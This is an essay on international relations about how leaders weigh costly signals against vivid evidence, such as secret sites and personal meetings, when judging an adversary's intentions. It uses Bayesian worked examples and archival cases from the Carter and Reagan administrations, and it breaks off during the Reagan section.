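# Vivid Discoveries and Costly Signals: How Leaders Judge an Adversary's Intentions

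## What are costly signals and vivid indicators?

Governments base their policy toward a rival partly on what they think the rival plans to do. Nobody outside the rival's leadership can observe those plans, so governments have to infer them from evidence. Political scientists disagree about which evidence governments should use and which they actually use. Much of the disagreement is about two kinds of evidence, costly signals and vivid indicators. A costly signal is an action that a state with different intentions would find too expensive or too constraining. A vivid indicator is evidence that holds attention because it is emotionally engaging, concrete or close at hand, whether or not it is also a costly signal.

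Suppose a government agrees to let foreign inspectors into its military laboratories. The inspectors will learn things it would rather keep secret, and expelling them later would cause a public quarrel. In the same month, another country's satellite photographs a large, undisclosed building in a remote valley. According to the theory of costly signals, the inspections are good evidence of peaceful plans, because a state with a weapons program to protect would be unlikely to accept them. The photograph is harder to interpret, since nobody sent it as a message and the building could have many uses. Yet a president might remember the photograph long after forgetting the inspection agreement.

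It takes archival evidence to tell whether leaders really behave like that president. The best-known study, political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and concluded that leaders often give more attention to vivid information than to costly signals. Her chief vivid indicator is the impression a leader forms of the other side's leaders by meeting them in person. A secret site is a facility that its owner has not disclosed and that others find through surveillance, spying or leaks. Discovering one may affect leaders as a meeting does, but that claim needs separate argument and evidence.

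### Intentions, and why assurances carry little information

Political intentions are what a state plans to do about the existing distribution of power and territory. They differ from what the state is able to do, and also from its motives, since one state may want more territory out of fear and another out of ambition. Yarhi-Milo sorts observers' assessments of a rival into three categories. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power and influence beyond its borders. A status quo state wants only to keep its relative position. An opportunistic state falls between the two, because it would like a change in its favor but does not actively seek one. It may keep plans ready in case an opportunity arises, but it does not act on them while it expects to lose a lot by doing so.

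The possibility that a state is opportunistic makes its intentions much harder to judge. An opportunistic state that faces strong opponents behaves like a status quo state, perhaps for decades, so its past conduct will not reveal the difference. Even conduct that stands out can mislead. The Japan Times' *Decoding intentions behind AI* (2023) gives two examples from crises: a government that evacuates civilians out of prudence may seem to be preparing for war, and one that holds back mobile weapons out of restraint may seem to be abandoning an ally.

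A government can ask a rival about its intentions, but a status quo rival and an expansionist one will both say they have no designs on anyone. The expansionist has reason to lie, because a government that believes this assurance will arm more slowly and watch less closely. Theorists call such statements cheap talk because a false one is as easy to make as a true one. Quek (2020) explains in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that a person cannot credibly convey private information when others know that she has an incentive to bluff. Even a truthful government therefore cannot prove its intentions by stating them. By this reasoning, observers should ignore assurances altogether.

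That conclusion is a little too strong. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, modeled negotiations in which a threat may damage two states' whole relationship as well as their dealings on the disputed issue. A state that cares little about the issue then has a reason not to pretend otherwise, since it might lose cooperation elsewhere. A threat can thus convey information even though the state gives up nothing at the time by making it. But this depends on threats being risky, and a government that professes peaceful aims runs no obvious risk of that kind. Trager's argument therefore gives less reason to think that assurances are informative, and assurances are the kind of talk that matters most when one state is trying to work out another's long-term plans.

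### How a cost makes an action informative

The logic of costly signals takes one line of algebra. Let *b* be what a government gains if its rival believes it to be peaceful. Let *c*ₚ be the cost of some action to a government that really is peaceful, and *c*ₕ the cost of the same action to a hostile one. The action separates the two when

*c*ₚ < *b* < *c*ₕ

Invented numbers can illustrate the inspections example. Being believed is worth 5 to either kind of government. A peaceful government loses 2 by admitting inspectors, because they see some unrelated secrets. A hostile government loses 10, because they find its weapons program. Only the peaceful government gains more than it loses, so only it admits inspectors, and the rival can correctly conclude that it is peaceful.

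The inequality also shows that a signal is informative because of the difference between *c*ₚ and *c*ₕ, not the size of either. If a goodwill ceremony costs 4 to both kinds of government, both will hold it, and if it costs 6 to both, neither will. The observer learns nothing in either case. Cheap talk is uninformative for the same reason, since its cost is the same for both kinds. Real cases are seldom so clear, so a careful observer asks about likelihood ratios (how much more probable the evidence is if the rival is hostile than if it is not) instead of expecting proof.

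International relations scholars took this reasoning from economics, where Michael Spence had used it to explain how sellers can reveal the quality of what they sell. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) adapted it to states and distinguished two ways a signal can be costly. A leader can sink costs by spending resources he cannot recover, as when he mobilizes troops. Or he can tie his hands by ensuring that he will suffer a penalty if he later goes back on his word. Fearon's main example of tying hands is the audience cost, the political punishment a leader suffers at home for breaking a public commitment.

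Fearon modeled both kinds of signal in a game between a state and a challenger and derived two results. The first is that in equilibrium leaders never bluff with either kind, meaning they do not send the signal and then give way when challenged. The second is that leaders do better on average by tying hands, even though the ability to do so raises the risk of war. They do better because tied hands carry no penalty if no challenge comes, whereas a mobilized army costs money regardless. The risk of war rises because a leader who has attached a penalty to retreating will find it hard to back out of a war he would rather avoid. Fearon noted a puzzle in the first result, since the logic that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to operate in every historical case.

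His model is about resolve, meaning whether a state will fight over something. Yarhi-Milo applies the idea to long-term intentions and looks at three types of costly behavior: joining or leaving binding international institutions, intervening in weaker states or withdrawing from them, and signing arms control agreements. A state that gives up offensive weapons under effective verification offers reassurance, while one that spends lives and money to overturn the status quo gives its neighbors good reason to think it hostile. Changes in armament can count as costly signals too. The theorist Charles Glaser, whom she quotes, argues that a state's military buildup can persuade a rival that the state is more dangerous than the rival had thought.

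In practice, signals usually combine the two mechanisms. Troop mobilization is the textbook case of sinking costs, but Quek points out that it also ties hands, and Fearon conceded that pure cases are few. The imaginary inspections also combine them. The government can't take back the secrets that inspectors have already seen, which is a sunk cost, and the quarrel that would follow their expulsion ties its hands.

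Quek also argues that the list of two is incomplete. A cost can fall now or later, and it may or may not depend on what the sender does next, which makes four combinations. He adds installment costs, which fall due in the future whatever the sender does next, and reducible costs, which the sender has already paid but can offset by keeping its word. He illustrates installment costs with a nuclear base that the United States maintains in an ally's territory. Building the base is a sunk cost, but the upkeep continues for as long as the base does, and he estimates it at about $260 million a year for one base. An ally wondering whether the Americans intend to stay has to form a belief about the future payments as well as the past ones.

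### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis drew a distinction between signals and indices that partly overlaps with this one. By Snyder's account in *Robert Jervis* (2000), Jervis's signals are statements of intention that an actor can make at little cost, while indices are hard to fake because they are too costly or too much a part of what the actor is. Snyder treats the pair as the forerunner of cheap talk and costly signals. The word "signal" therefore changes meaning between the two literatures, and the later "costly signal" is closer to Jervis's indices than to his signals.

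Yarhi-Milo uses "index" to mean evidence that the observer believes the other side cannot easily manipulate. Two observers can therefore disagree about whether something is an index without either being wrong about the facts. Her example is social unrest. Some policymakers believe that governments in trouble at home start wars abroad to divert attention. They treat riots in a rival's cities as an index of aggressive plans, and they trust it because hardly any government would stage riots against itself to create a false impression. A colleague who rejects this theory of diversionary war learns nothing about the rival's foreign policy from the same riots.

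The building in the valley looks more like an index than a costly signal. Its owner tried to hide it, so it presumably wasn't put there to impress anyone. The secrecy makes the building hard to dismiss as staged, but doesn't establish what it indicates. One adviser may believe that states hide what they intend to use, and another that they hide what they are afraid of losing, so the two will draw different conclusions about the rival's plans from the same photograph.

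### What makes evidence vivid

The standard definition of vividness comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, whose book *Human Inference* (1980) Yarhi-Milo cites. Vivid information is emotionally interesting, concrete enough to picture, and close to the person in sensory experience, space or time. *Beyond the Obvious*, a study of mental imagery and decision-making, gives the example of someone who is thinking of leaving a job. The company's benefits may matter more to that person, but a recent argument with a co-worker comes to mind first.

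Vividness is thought to affect judgment through memory. People remember vivid information better, so they have more of it available when they draw a conclusion and give it more weight than its reliability justifies. Nisbett and Eugene Borgida had earlier suggested that people may follow a kind of "eyewitness" principle, treating what they have seen and heard for themselves as more valid than a report. Abstract evidence gets less weight through the same process, so Yarhi-Milo expects leaders to be reluctant to rely on counts of the adversary's weapons or the contents of its military manuals, even when that evidence is extremely reliable.

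A personal meeting is strong on all three components of vividness, because the leaders are in the same room and can see each other's expressions and moods. Hall and Yarhi-Milo argue in *The Personal Touch* (2012) that leaders treat such impressions as credible indicators of sincerity, alongside costly signals and sometimes in their place. A satellite photograph is concrete, and the discovery that a rival has been hiding something may well provoke anger or alarm. It is weaker on nearness, because the valley is far away, the leader sees it only in a picture, and an analyst probably has to explain which gray rectangle matters. Vividness also depends heavily on presentation, since the same building would hardly be vivid as one more line in a table of facilities.

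### Costly, vivid, both or neither

Cost and vividness vary independently because cost depends on what the action would have meant for a sender with other plans, while vividness depends on how the evidence reaches the receiver. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) observe in *The Price of Peace* that the standard models treat a signal's costliness as a property of the signal, whatever the receiver perceives.

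Evidence can be costly without being vivid. The SALT II treaty, which the Soviet Union signed in June 1979, called for both superpowers to reduce their strategic forces to 2,250 delivery vehicles (the missiles and bombers that carry nuclear weapons). The limit was costly because it was a serious constraint, but it was not vivid because it was a number in a legal text. A friendly dinner between two heads of government is vivid but not costly, since an expansionist can also be charming for an evening. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan at the end of 1979 was both costly and vivid, since it was a full-scale use of military force with soldiers, tanks and deaths. A foreign ministry's routine statement that its country threatens nobody is neither costly nor vivid.

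The undisclosed building does not clearly belong in any of these four categories. It cost money, but the spending is informative only if a peaceful government would have been much less willing to do it, and an outsider cannot judge that without knowing what the building is for. Its vividness depends on who sees the evidence and in what form.

The same uncertainty applies to a newer kind of facility, the AI cluster, a large group of specialized chips housed together and networked to train or run AI models. A state might hide a cluster to conceal how advanced its AI work is, to evade a limit on computing power it had agreed to, or simply to protect expensive equipment from sabotage and attack.

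## How far should each kind of evidence move a careful observer?

A leader who reacts strongly to a photograph and weakly to a treaty may be making a mistake, or may be weighing both correctly. Judging this requires a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's psychology, and probability theory offers one. It combines what an observer believed before the evidence arrived with how probable that evidence is under each hypothesis, and gives the belief the observer should hold afterwards. Those probabilities have to come from outside probability theory, and for costly signals they come from a theory about which states would be willing to send such signals.

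The answer matters for policy. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The standard prescription for a greedy rival is deterrence, which means building military advantages and communicating resolve. With an insecure rival, the same policy runs into the security dilemma, in which states that want only safety frighten each other by arming. A government that puts the chance of hostility at 15 percent may therefore want quite a different policy from one that puts it at 50 percent.

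### Why the same concession costs a hostile state more

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) credits Glaser, Jervis and Andrew Kydd with the argument that a state can show peaceful intentions by cutting its forces, passing up an easy chance to expand, or investing in mainly defensive weapons. These steps interfere with plans to attack, so a state with such plans gives up more by taking them than a peaceful state does. The peaceful state still gives up something, because a smaller army protects it less well.

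Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asked whether the difference between peaceful and hostile states remains when both are afraid. In his game, two players each choose twice whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing whether the other is peaceful or hostile. He concluded that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

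Yoder and Haynes ran the game for money. In the second round, a player who cooperates with a defector gets nothing, while two defectors get 33 cents each, so peaceful and hostile players both lose 33 cents by trusting a defector. If the partner cooperates, a peaceful player earns $1 by cooperating and 67 cents by defecting, while a hostile player earns 67 cents by cooperating and $1 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore equally risky for both, but the hostile player also gives up the profit from exploiting a cooperative partner.

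The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by a factor that sets the stakes. At a factor of 0.2, a hostile player gives up about 7 cents by cooperating with a partner who cooperates. If that wins the partner's trust, he can gain 67 cents by betraying it in the second round, so he has good reason to cooperate and his partner learns little. At a factor of 2, he would give up 67 cents, but a peaceful player who misjudged her partner would lose as much and may not dare to cooperate. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, call this the Goldilocks problem and doubt that the stakes are ever right. Kydd answers that for rational players some range of stakes always works, however low their initial trust, because the peaceful player is always more willing to cooperate than the hostile one.

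The laboratory results support Kydd's mechanism more strongly than his optimism about cooperation. Among 321 players, almost all undergraduates, peaceful players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. If half the players were peaceful, those shares would correspond to likelihood ratios (other players relative to peaceful ones) of about 0.7 and 0.2, so the costlier move was much stronger evidence of peaceful intentions. Players' trust also rose more after costlier moves. But even in the most favorable condition, only 54 percent of peaceful pairs cooperated in the second round, whereas Kydd's model predicts that all would.

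How much a concession reveals also depends on what the observer offers in return. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* presents a model in which a government that reliably rewards cooperation gives hostile states a strong reason to cooperate, which makes cooperation a less credible sign of peaceful aims. In the previous section's inequality, a generous reward raises *b*, possibly above the concession's cost to a hostile state. A government that offers trade and aid in exchange for inspections may get more inspections but learn less from each acceptance.

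Peaceful states sometimes refuse inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough of a state's arming to assure others that it is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. Where no arrangement does both, a peaceful government may turn inspectors away. Fearon writes in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that an informative signal must be one that a state with less resolve *might* not wish to send, so the observer still has to estimate how much less likely such a state would be to send it.

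### The updating rule

The rule for combining such estimates with an earlier belief is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 30 percent chance of hostility is odds of 3 to 7. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Evidence with a ratio above 1 is more probable if the rival is hostile than if it is not, so it should raise the observer's estimate of hostility, while a ratio below 1 should lower that estimate.

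Intelligence agencies have tried to work this way. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes CIA research in which analysts judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item, and a computer updated the odds. In one example, foreign troops deploy to a border area. The analyst thinks this is twice as likely if war is imminent as if it is not, so the ratio is 2 and the odds of war double. Analysts never have to say whether war is coming, so they have no earlier verdict to defend.

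People easily confuse how well a piece of evidence fits a hypothesis with how much it supports that hypothesis. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* gives an example from the CIA's work on the Middle East in the 1970s. An analyst puts the chance that Israel is planning a major offensive against Syria at 10 percent. Israel's finance minister then describes the economic situation as one of "war and scarcity". The analyst thinks such a remark 99 percent likely if Israel is planning an attack, but also 80 percent likely if it isn't. The remark sounds ominous, but it is only about 1.24 times as likely if Israel is planning an attack as if it isn't, so the estimate rises only to 12 percent.

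A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the observer's belief unchanged, even when the message happens to be true. Fearon's account of July 1914 gives an example. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had reason to exaggerate its resolve. A few days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Russia did fight. German leaders had defensible grounds for discounting the warning, but those grounds were a reason to look for other evidence, not to expect Russia to stay out.

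### A worked example

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival is hostile, then learns that searchers have found a secret site and that the rival has accepted costly inspections at its declared facilities. The numbers here are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if hostile | Probability if peaceful | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchers find a secret site | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
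| Rival accepts inspections | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The site alone would double the odds from 3/7 to 6/7 and raise the estimate to 46 percent. The inspections alone would lower it to 8 percent. If the two pieces of evidence are independent once one knows the rival's type, the observer multiplies both ratios:

3/7 × 2 × 0.2 ≈ 0.17

These odds correspond to a probability of about 15 percent. The discovery is bad news, but the inspections are stronger evidence in the other direction, so the observer should end up less worried than at the start.

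Now take an observer who gives the vivid discovery too much weight and the costly signal too little. An exponent on each ratio can represent this: an exponent of 1 is the correct weight, 0 means ignoring the evidence, and anything above 1 means overreacting to it. Suppose this observer squares the site's ratio, which makes it 4, and raises the inspections' ratio to the power 0.25, which moves it from 0.2 to about 0.67. The odds become

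3/7 × 4 × 0.67 ≈ 1.15

or about 53 percent. Both observers began at 30 percent and received the same news, and they now disagree about whether the rival is probably hostile.

Yarhi-Milo explains that Bayesian observers can disagree because they start from different beliefs, but that two who start with the same belief and the same degree of uncertainty should respond in the same way to what a costly signal reveals. Under her own hypothesis, some leaders may not update at all on such a signal.

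The exponents might have a cause other than vividness. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, report that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. In the example, the site is weaker evidence (2 to 1) than the inspections (5 to 1), so someone with this habit would err in the same direction even if both were described dully. To show that vividness is the cause, a researcher would have to compare vivid and dull evidence of the same strength.

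### When a discovery undercuts an earlier signal

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if states with a discovered site are as likely to accept inspections as other states of the same type, hostile or peaceful. That is doubtful here. Inspections reassured the observer because they would expose a hostile state's weapons work. If that work can continue at the hidden site, inspectors elsewhere won't see it, and a hostile state loses less by accepting inspections. In the previous section's invented figures, a hostile government gained 5 from being believed and lost 10 from inspections. With the real program in the remote valley, the loss might fall to 3, and the government would gain overall by letting the inspectors in.

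Suppose, then, that a hostile state with such a site accepts inspections with probability 0.4, while the figure for a peaceful state stays at 0.5. The ratio for the inspections rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the calculation becomes

3/7 × 2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.69

which is about 41 percent. The observer has given the discovery no extra weight, and has still moved from 30 percent up to 41 instead of down to 15.

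An observer can't consistently hold both figures for a hostile state, 0.1 and 0.4. If searchers will find a site in 60 percent of hostile states, and 40 percent of those states accept inspections, then at least 24 percent of all hostile states accept them. An observer who had considered hidden sites from the start would not have used 0.1, and the inspections would have lowered that observer's estimate to no less than 17 percent, instead of to 8. The discovery is therefore evidence about the rival, and it also shows an observer who had overlooked hidden sites that the inspections were less reassuring than they had seemed.

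Zlotnick found the same difficulty with warnings of war. Suppose a large country has threatened a small neighbor for weeks and then moves troops to the border. The movement probably raises the odds of invasion only slightly. "No invasion" covers both heavy pressure short of war and no serious pressure, and the threats have already made the second very unlikely. A country applying heavy pressure would probably move troops too, so the ratio is close to 1. "Hostile" likewise covers both states that have somewhere to hide their work and states that don't, and the discovery changes which kind the observer should consider more likely.

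How far the discovery undercuts the inspections depends on what the rival agreed to. If inspectors may visit undeclared places at short notice, a hidden site offers little shelter and the original 0.1 may be about right. Evidence about current policy also loses value as it ages because, as Zlotnick notes, governments reconsider their decisions. A leader who gives little weight to a ten-year-old agreement may be allowing for that, although in the arithmetic this would look the same as the exponent of 0.25.

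Bias is therefore hard to prove from an observer's final estimate. Even 53 percent could come from correct reasoning. If a hostile state with a hidden site would accept inspections two times out of three, because they make good cover, then accepting them is mild evidence of hostility, and the rule gives about 53 percent. A historian who knew only that a leader moved from 30 percent to 53 percent could not tell this reasoning from an overreaction to a photograph. The leader's stated reasons would help, since an objection that the inspectors had no access to the valley would suggest correct reasoning. A leader who never mentioned the inspections, or who had thought them worthless before anyone found the site, can't have been reasoning this way.

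### How hard did the searchers look?

Whether a site is discovered also depends on how hard people search, but in the simplest case that effort doesn't change how much a find should count as evidence. Suppose a hostile state has an 80 percent chance of having one hidden site and a peaceful state has a 40 percent chance. Searchers who find three-quarters of such sites have a 0.6 probability of finding one in the hostile state and 0.3 in the peaceful state, as in the table. For searchers who find only a quarter, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. The ratio is 2 either way, because search effort multiplies both probabilities by the same factor.

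The result changes when states have several undisclosed facilities, as a large state probably does. Suppose a hostile state has four and a peaceful one has two, and searchers have the same independent chance of finding each facility. If that chance is 10 percent, they find at least one in 34 percent of hostile states and 19 percent of peaceful ones, a ratio of 1.8. At 50 percent, the figures are 94 and 75 percent, and the ratio falls to 1.25. At 90 percent, they almost always find at least one in either kind of state, so finding one barely helps an observer distinguish between them. The observer would then learn more from the number of sites or from what they contain.

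An unsuccessful search is also evidence. If searchers have a 50 percent chance of finding each site, they find nothing in about 6 percent of hostile states and 25 percent of peaceful ones. That ratio of 0.25 makes finding nothing considerably stronger evidence than finding something. But officials are unlikely to show a president photographs from a search that found nothing, so a leader who relies on vivid material will tend to hear only about successful searches.

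Governments also search hardest in countries they already distrust, so they find more there, and the finds can seem to confirm the distrust. In the CIA project that Schweitzer describes, analysts submitted items that related to possible hostilities and left out whatever they judged irrelevant. Selection like this can make a collection alarming even when every item in it is accurate. A careful observer therefore has to ask how likely the same search, with the same instructions, would be to turn up similar evidence in a peaceful country.

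### The price of secrecy

The biased observer treated the site as having a ratio of 4 when its ratio was 2. But 4 would be correct if a peaceful state had a 15 percent chance of producing such a discovery instead of 30 percent. The expense of secrecy might justify the lower figure. A government that builds in secret may have to bury the structure, disguise its power supply, restrict its workforce, and risk a scandal. If peaceful governments seldom think that worthwhile, the spending distinguishes hostile states from peaceful ones much as a costly signal does, even though the government meant to keep it hidden. A strong reaction to a vivid discovery may therefore be a reaction to the expense of hiding the site.

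Fearon lists building weapons among the costly signals a government can use to back its announcements. This works because others can see the weapons. His account of why states conceal their capabilities is more useful for judging a hidden site. They may fear that disclosure would leave them militarily vulnerable or reduce the chances of a successful first strike. The first motive fits a frightened state at least as well as a greedy one, and the second is more worrying. A deeply buried shelter may therefore cost more than a hidden missile base but be weaker evidence of plans to attack.

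### When the likelihood depends on the prior

So far the prior and the likelihood ratio have been separate. The prior is how probable the observer thinks hostility is, and the ratio is a judgment about what hostile and peaceful states would do. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun model motivated skepticism, the tendency to discount unwelcome evidence, by letting the likelihood depend on the prior. In their account, the more firmly an observer believes that a rival is hostile, the less a conciliatory act seems to distinguish hostile states from peaceful ones.

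In another invented example, a dove puts the chance that a rival is hostile at 30 percent and a hawk puts it at 70. Both learn that the rival has accepted inspections, and for simplicity there is no secret site. If both use the ratio of 0.2, the dove falls to 8 percent and the hawk to 32, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to 24. But suppose the hawk's distrust leads him to reason that a hostile government would probably accept inspections in order to deceive everyone. He raises the probability of that from 0.1 to 0.4, which gives him a ratio of 0.8. He then ends at 65 percent, and the gap grows from 40 points to 57. Kertzer and his co-authors also found in survey experiments that the same costly signal can widen the disagreement between hawks and doves.

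The hawk calculates correctly but uses his distrust twice, first in his prior and again when he estimates what a hostile state would do. The second estimate already assumes that the state is hostile, so it should not depend on how likely he thinks that is. In practice, this error is hard to distinguish from honest disagreement. The hawk may have studied governments that cheated under inspection, and that experience could justify raising both his prior and his 0.4. A better test is whether his estimate of what hostile states do changes when only his attitude to this rival changes.

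Zlotnick's procedure would not fully prevent the problem. The computer applies the prior, but the analyst still supplies the likelihood ratio, and distrust can affect that ratio. He notes a related risk that when a report's accuracy is doubtful, analysts find the source harder to believe if the report contradicts what they already think. Some of this doubt is reasonable, because an improbable report is more likely to be false. But the analyst counts the doubt twice if he lowers the report's likelihood ratio because of it and then multiplies that ratio by prior odds that already reflect it.

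## What did leaders rely on in the archival cases?

Historians can rarely tell from a leader's final estimate whether he weighed the evidence well, so they also need to know when he changed his mind and what reasons he gave. Yarhi-Milo looked for both in three cases: the Carter administration's assessments of the Soviet Union (1977–1980), the second Reagan administration's (1985–1988), and the British government's assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s. She used archives and interviews with former decision-makers and intelligence officials, and published her findings in the 2013 article and, at greater length, in the book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014).

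### The theses and the tests

Yarhi-Milo compared three theses about how observers judge an adversary's intentions. Under the capabilities thesis, they judge by the adversary's military strength. They might do this because they assume the worst of any powerful state, or because they treat a change in armament as a costly signal. Either way, they should see the adversary as more hostile when it builds up its forces and less hostile when it cuts them.

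Under the behavior thesis, observers judge a rival's intentions by its costly actions other than armament, such as invading a weaker state or leaving a binding institution. Arms control treaties help separate this thesis from the capabilities thesis. If leaders reason from behavior, their opinion of the rival should change when it signs a treaty, and they should mention the signature. If they reason from capabilities, their opinion should change only once the treaty has reduced the rival's forces. A leader who responds to the signature because he expects the cuts would be evidence for both theses.

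Her own selective attention thesis holds that leaders and intelligence agencies notice and believe different kinds of evidence. She expects agencies to rely mostly on the military inventories they spend their time counting. For leaders, she proposes the subjective credibility hypothesis, which has three parts. First, a leader who already distrusts a rival will tend to attribute its concessions to deception or economic trouble, while taking its hostile acts at face value. Second, leaders have personal theories about which behavior reveals a state's plans, like the officials who disagree about whether riots foreshadow war. Third, leaders are influenced by vivid information, above all their impressions from meetings. According to Global Policy's *Book Review*, the 2014 book makes vividness a separate hypothesis and adds another competing thesis, that observers judge a rival's intentions by its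 military doctrine.

She applied two tests to each case. The first was whether assessments changed when a thesis implied they should, and in the right direction. The second was whether leaders cited the kind of evidence they would use if the thesis were right. The second test guards against coincidence, since a leader may change his mind just after a treaty for unrelated reasons.

Two of the cases should favor the theses that compete with Yarhi-Milo's. German rearmament in the 1930s was so fast that if leaders ever reason from capabilities, they should have done so then. Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions in the late 1980s were so costly that they should have reassured anyone who follows the behavior thesis. But according to Global Policy, Yarhi-Milo also considers the Reagan case the easiest one for her own selective attention thesis. An improvement in Reagan's opinion of Soviet intentions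 therefore fits both theses, so when and why it improved matters more for choosing between them.

### Carter, Brzezinski and Vance

During Jimmy Carter's first year in office, he and his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought the Soviet Union was opportunistic at worst. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was more pessimistic, but his weekly reports to Carter show that even he hoped the Soviets would remain fairly cooperative.

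The three men began to diverge over the Horn of Africa. In early 1978, Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia expel a Somali army. Brzezinski wrote in January that the Soviets were exploiting turbulence in Africa, perhaps by design and perhaps because they saw an opportunity. On February 17 he sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet conduct into benign, neutral and malignant. The table didn't mention military capabilities, and some of the conduct in it was not costly. By March he had decided that the Soviet Union was in Ethiopia because it had "a larger design in mind".

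Vance saw the same operations as "attempts to exploit targets of opportunity". Brzezinski's influence alarmed him so much that in May 1978 he asked Carter for a formal review of relations with the Soviet Union. Carter's public statements became harsher, but he still regarded Soviet actions in the Horn as opportunistic. He and Vance also rejected Brzezinski's view that a Soviet brigade in Cuba, the subject of an uproar in the fall of 1979, showed expansionist aims.

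Carter changed his mind when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. On January 20, 1980, he said that nothing else the Soviets had done during his presidency had changed his opinion of their ultimate goals so dramatically. He reasoned partly from the invasion itself, in which the Soviets had sent their own troops in force into a previously nonaligned country. He called this a radical departure from their policy since the Second World War.

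The other part was personal. Carter had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna in June 1979, and had told Congress that the two understood each other better "as leaders and as men". According to Global Policy, he had also asked Brezhnev at that meeting to end Soviet interventions in Africa. When Brezhnev justified the invasion by claiming that the Afghan government had requested the troops, Carter took it as an insult to his intelligence. Yarhi-Milo cites the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who think Carter exaggerated how far Soviet actions were aimed at him personally.

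Vance could see why others found the invasion significant, but he called it an "aberration" and thought the Soviets' main motive was defensive. He still considered them opportunistic long afterwards.

All this happened during a Soviet military buildup. American intelligence estimated that by 1980 or 1981 Soviet forces would be able to destroy about four-fifths of America's Minuteman missile silos. Yet none of the three men cited the buildup as the reason for his view of Soviet intentions. When Brzezinski told Carter in 1977 that Soviet programs went beyond what deterrence required, he added that he didn't know why the Soviets were doing it. The behavior thesis fits these cases better, because Brzezinski and Carter both reasoned from interventions. But it doesn't explain why the intervention in the Horn changed Brzezinski's assessment but not Carter's, or why the one in Afghanistan changed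 Carter's but not Vance's.

A defender of costly signals could reply that people with different priors will reach different conclusions. Suppose that by December 1979 Carter put the chance of an expansionist Soviet Union at 40 percent, because the Horn had already worried him, and Vance put it at 15. Both would have said that the Soviets were probably not expansionist. If both then judged the invasion four times as likely from an expansionist state as from any other, Carter's estimate would rise to 73 percent and Vance's to 41. Only Carter would announce a change of mind, although both had given the evidence the same weight. Yarhi-Milo's three categories are too coarse for timing alone to rule this out.

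Vance's reasons count against that explanation. He treated the invasion as an exception with a local, defensive cause, not as strong evidence that fell short of convincing him, which amounts to a likelihood ratio close to 1. The subjective credibility hypothesis predicts this sort of disagreement about the evidence itself.

The hypothesis has its own weakness because it can explain almost any outcome. It attributes Carter's change largely to vividness and Vance's constancy to expectations, but it could also have explained Vance changing and Carter not. Yarhi-Milo concedes in a footnote that it can't predict when someone will change his assessment. It can only predict who is more likely to change, given what each person believed at the start. That prediction holds here, since Brzezinski, the most suspicious of the three, decided that the Soviets were expansionist well before Carter did.

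### Reagan, Shultz and Weinberger

Ronald Reagan was convinced throughout his first term that the Soviet Union wanted to dominate the world, and in 1983 he called it an "evil empire". In Moscow in May 1988, he said that the phrase belonged to another era. American defense officials believed for most of the time between those statements that Soviet military power was growing, so under the capabilities thesis he should have stayed as suspicious.

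The timing fits the behavior thesis much better. Yarhi-Milo doesn't count Gorbachev's proposals of 1985 and 1986 as costly. In 1987, however, he accepted unequal cuts in intermediate-range missiles under what became the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In February 1988 he publicly confirmed that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, and later that year he set out to restructure the Soviet political system.

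Reagan met Gorbachev four times: at Geneva in November 1985, Reykjavik in October 1986, Washington in December 1987 and Moscow in May 1988. A good impression was apparently not enough to convince him. A month after Geneva he still believed that Gorbachev was dedicated to traditional Soviet goals, and in 1986 he said he had "no illusions" about Soviet intentions. He began to reconsider during 1987, largely because Gorbachev accepted the American proposal on intermediate-range missiles. Even that spring, by his own account, he could tell that something was happening in the Soviet Union but not what it was.

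Two developments in 1988 persuaded both Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz. One was the start of the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan. The Brezhnev Doctrine of 1968 had claimed a Soviet right to intervene in any Eastern bloc country that seemed to be abandoning communist rule. Shultz explained that people in the administration expected a withdrawal to violate both that doctrine and the principle of "never letting go". The lost money and lives therefore mattered less to them than a theory about what kind of state would withdraw. The other development was Gorbachev's domestic reform program, which included competitive elections with secret ballots, term limits and an independent judiciary.

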